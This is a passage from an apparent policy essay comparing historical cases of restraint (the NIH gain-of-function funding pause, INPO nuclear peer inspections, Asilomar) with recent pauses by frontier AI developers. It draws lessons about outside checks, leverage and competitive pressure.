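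Deciding which research the funding pause covered was harder than withholding the money. In 2016 the NIH ruled that the pause did not cover a project on bat coronaviruses run by the American group EcoHealth Alliance with a laboratory in Wuhan. The NIH set a precise limit but relied on the researchers to report crossing it. If an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original, they had to stop and tell the NIH at once. In 2021 the NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed.

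The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a panel to weigh the risks and benefits of such projects before funding them. Agreeing on this procedure had taken more than three years. It did not last, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

The case shows the risks of open-ended pauses and vague definitions for AI, and how much a funder can do without a new law. No government funds most frontier AI research, so a government that wanted a pause would need other leverage, such as licences, public contracts or access to chips. Exempting ten of 21 projects could have reflected careful judgement or a loose rule. An agency that granted exceptions to a waiting period for AI would have to publish enough for people to tell which it was.

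### Peer inspection of nuclear plants

American electricity companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. INPO teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each site about every two years, usually for around two weeks, and grade its operation. INPO does not publish the grades, but it tells the chief executives how their plants compare with the rest.

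A company could defect by spending too little on training or maintenance, but it would have trouble hiding this from experienced operators, and a poor grade can raise its insurance costs. The industry's shared insurer also requires INPO membership, so leaving is expensive. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), his study of the institute, Joseph Rees gives another reason for companies to cooperate. After Three Mile Island, they believed that one more serious accident at any plant could shut down every plant.

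INPO's limits became clear at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO inspectors had criticised the plant for years, but it hadn't changed enough. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found operators asleep in the control room and shut the plant down. Peer pressure worked much better once the shutdown had stopped the plant from earning money. INPO sent the owner's board a harsh letter about the company's management, and the company's top executives soon left.

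INPO is still operating, so the restraint has not ended. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s, although new federal rules and better equipment probably contributed.

Frontier developers share some of the electricity companies' fear that a disaster at one company could bring harsh laws on all of them. But OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and have reason to hide their methods, whereas most American nuclear plants in 1979 belonged to local monopolies that could charge customers for approved safety costs and lost nothing by helping another plant. INPO improved how companies ran existing plants, but it never tried to limit how quickly they built better ones. It is therefore a poor model for limiting the pace of AI development, though a good one for shared safety inspections.

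### When people have held back

In every case except Anthropic's November delay, restraint followed an accident or a specific danger. Even that delay came at the end of a year of incidents across the industry. Waiting for a warning is risky if the first serious accident is very large, so thresholds and waiting periods would have to prompt restraint instead.

Restraint also required little sacrifice in these cases. OpenAI's two pauses lasted weeks, and Anthropic's six-week delay is shorter than the few months that usually separate the leading companies. The biologists gave up certain experiments for seven months but could do others. Mythos probably required the most sacrifice of the 2026 cases, but Anthropic believed it was ahead at the time. None of the company pauses shows what a developer would do if waiting longer meant losing its place at the frontier.

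Outside checks mattered most where the checker could withhold something. The NIH could withhold grants, and the nuclear regulator could close a plant. At Asilomar, the wish for colleagues' approval was enough to restrain scientists, but only while they could make little money by ignoring the agreed limits. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have no comparable power.

These conclusions rest on very little evidence: five recent decisions by two companies, all within about five months, and three older cases that people remember partly because they became famous. Attempts at restraint that collapsed early, or that nobody announced, are easy to miss. The cases also differ in so many ways that nobody can say which condition was essential. None of them involved close commercial rivals who agreed to limit their progress and let an outsider decide when they could resume.
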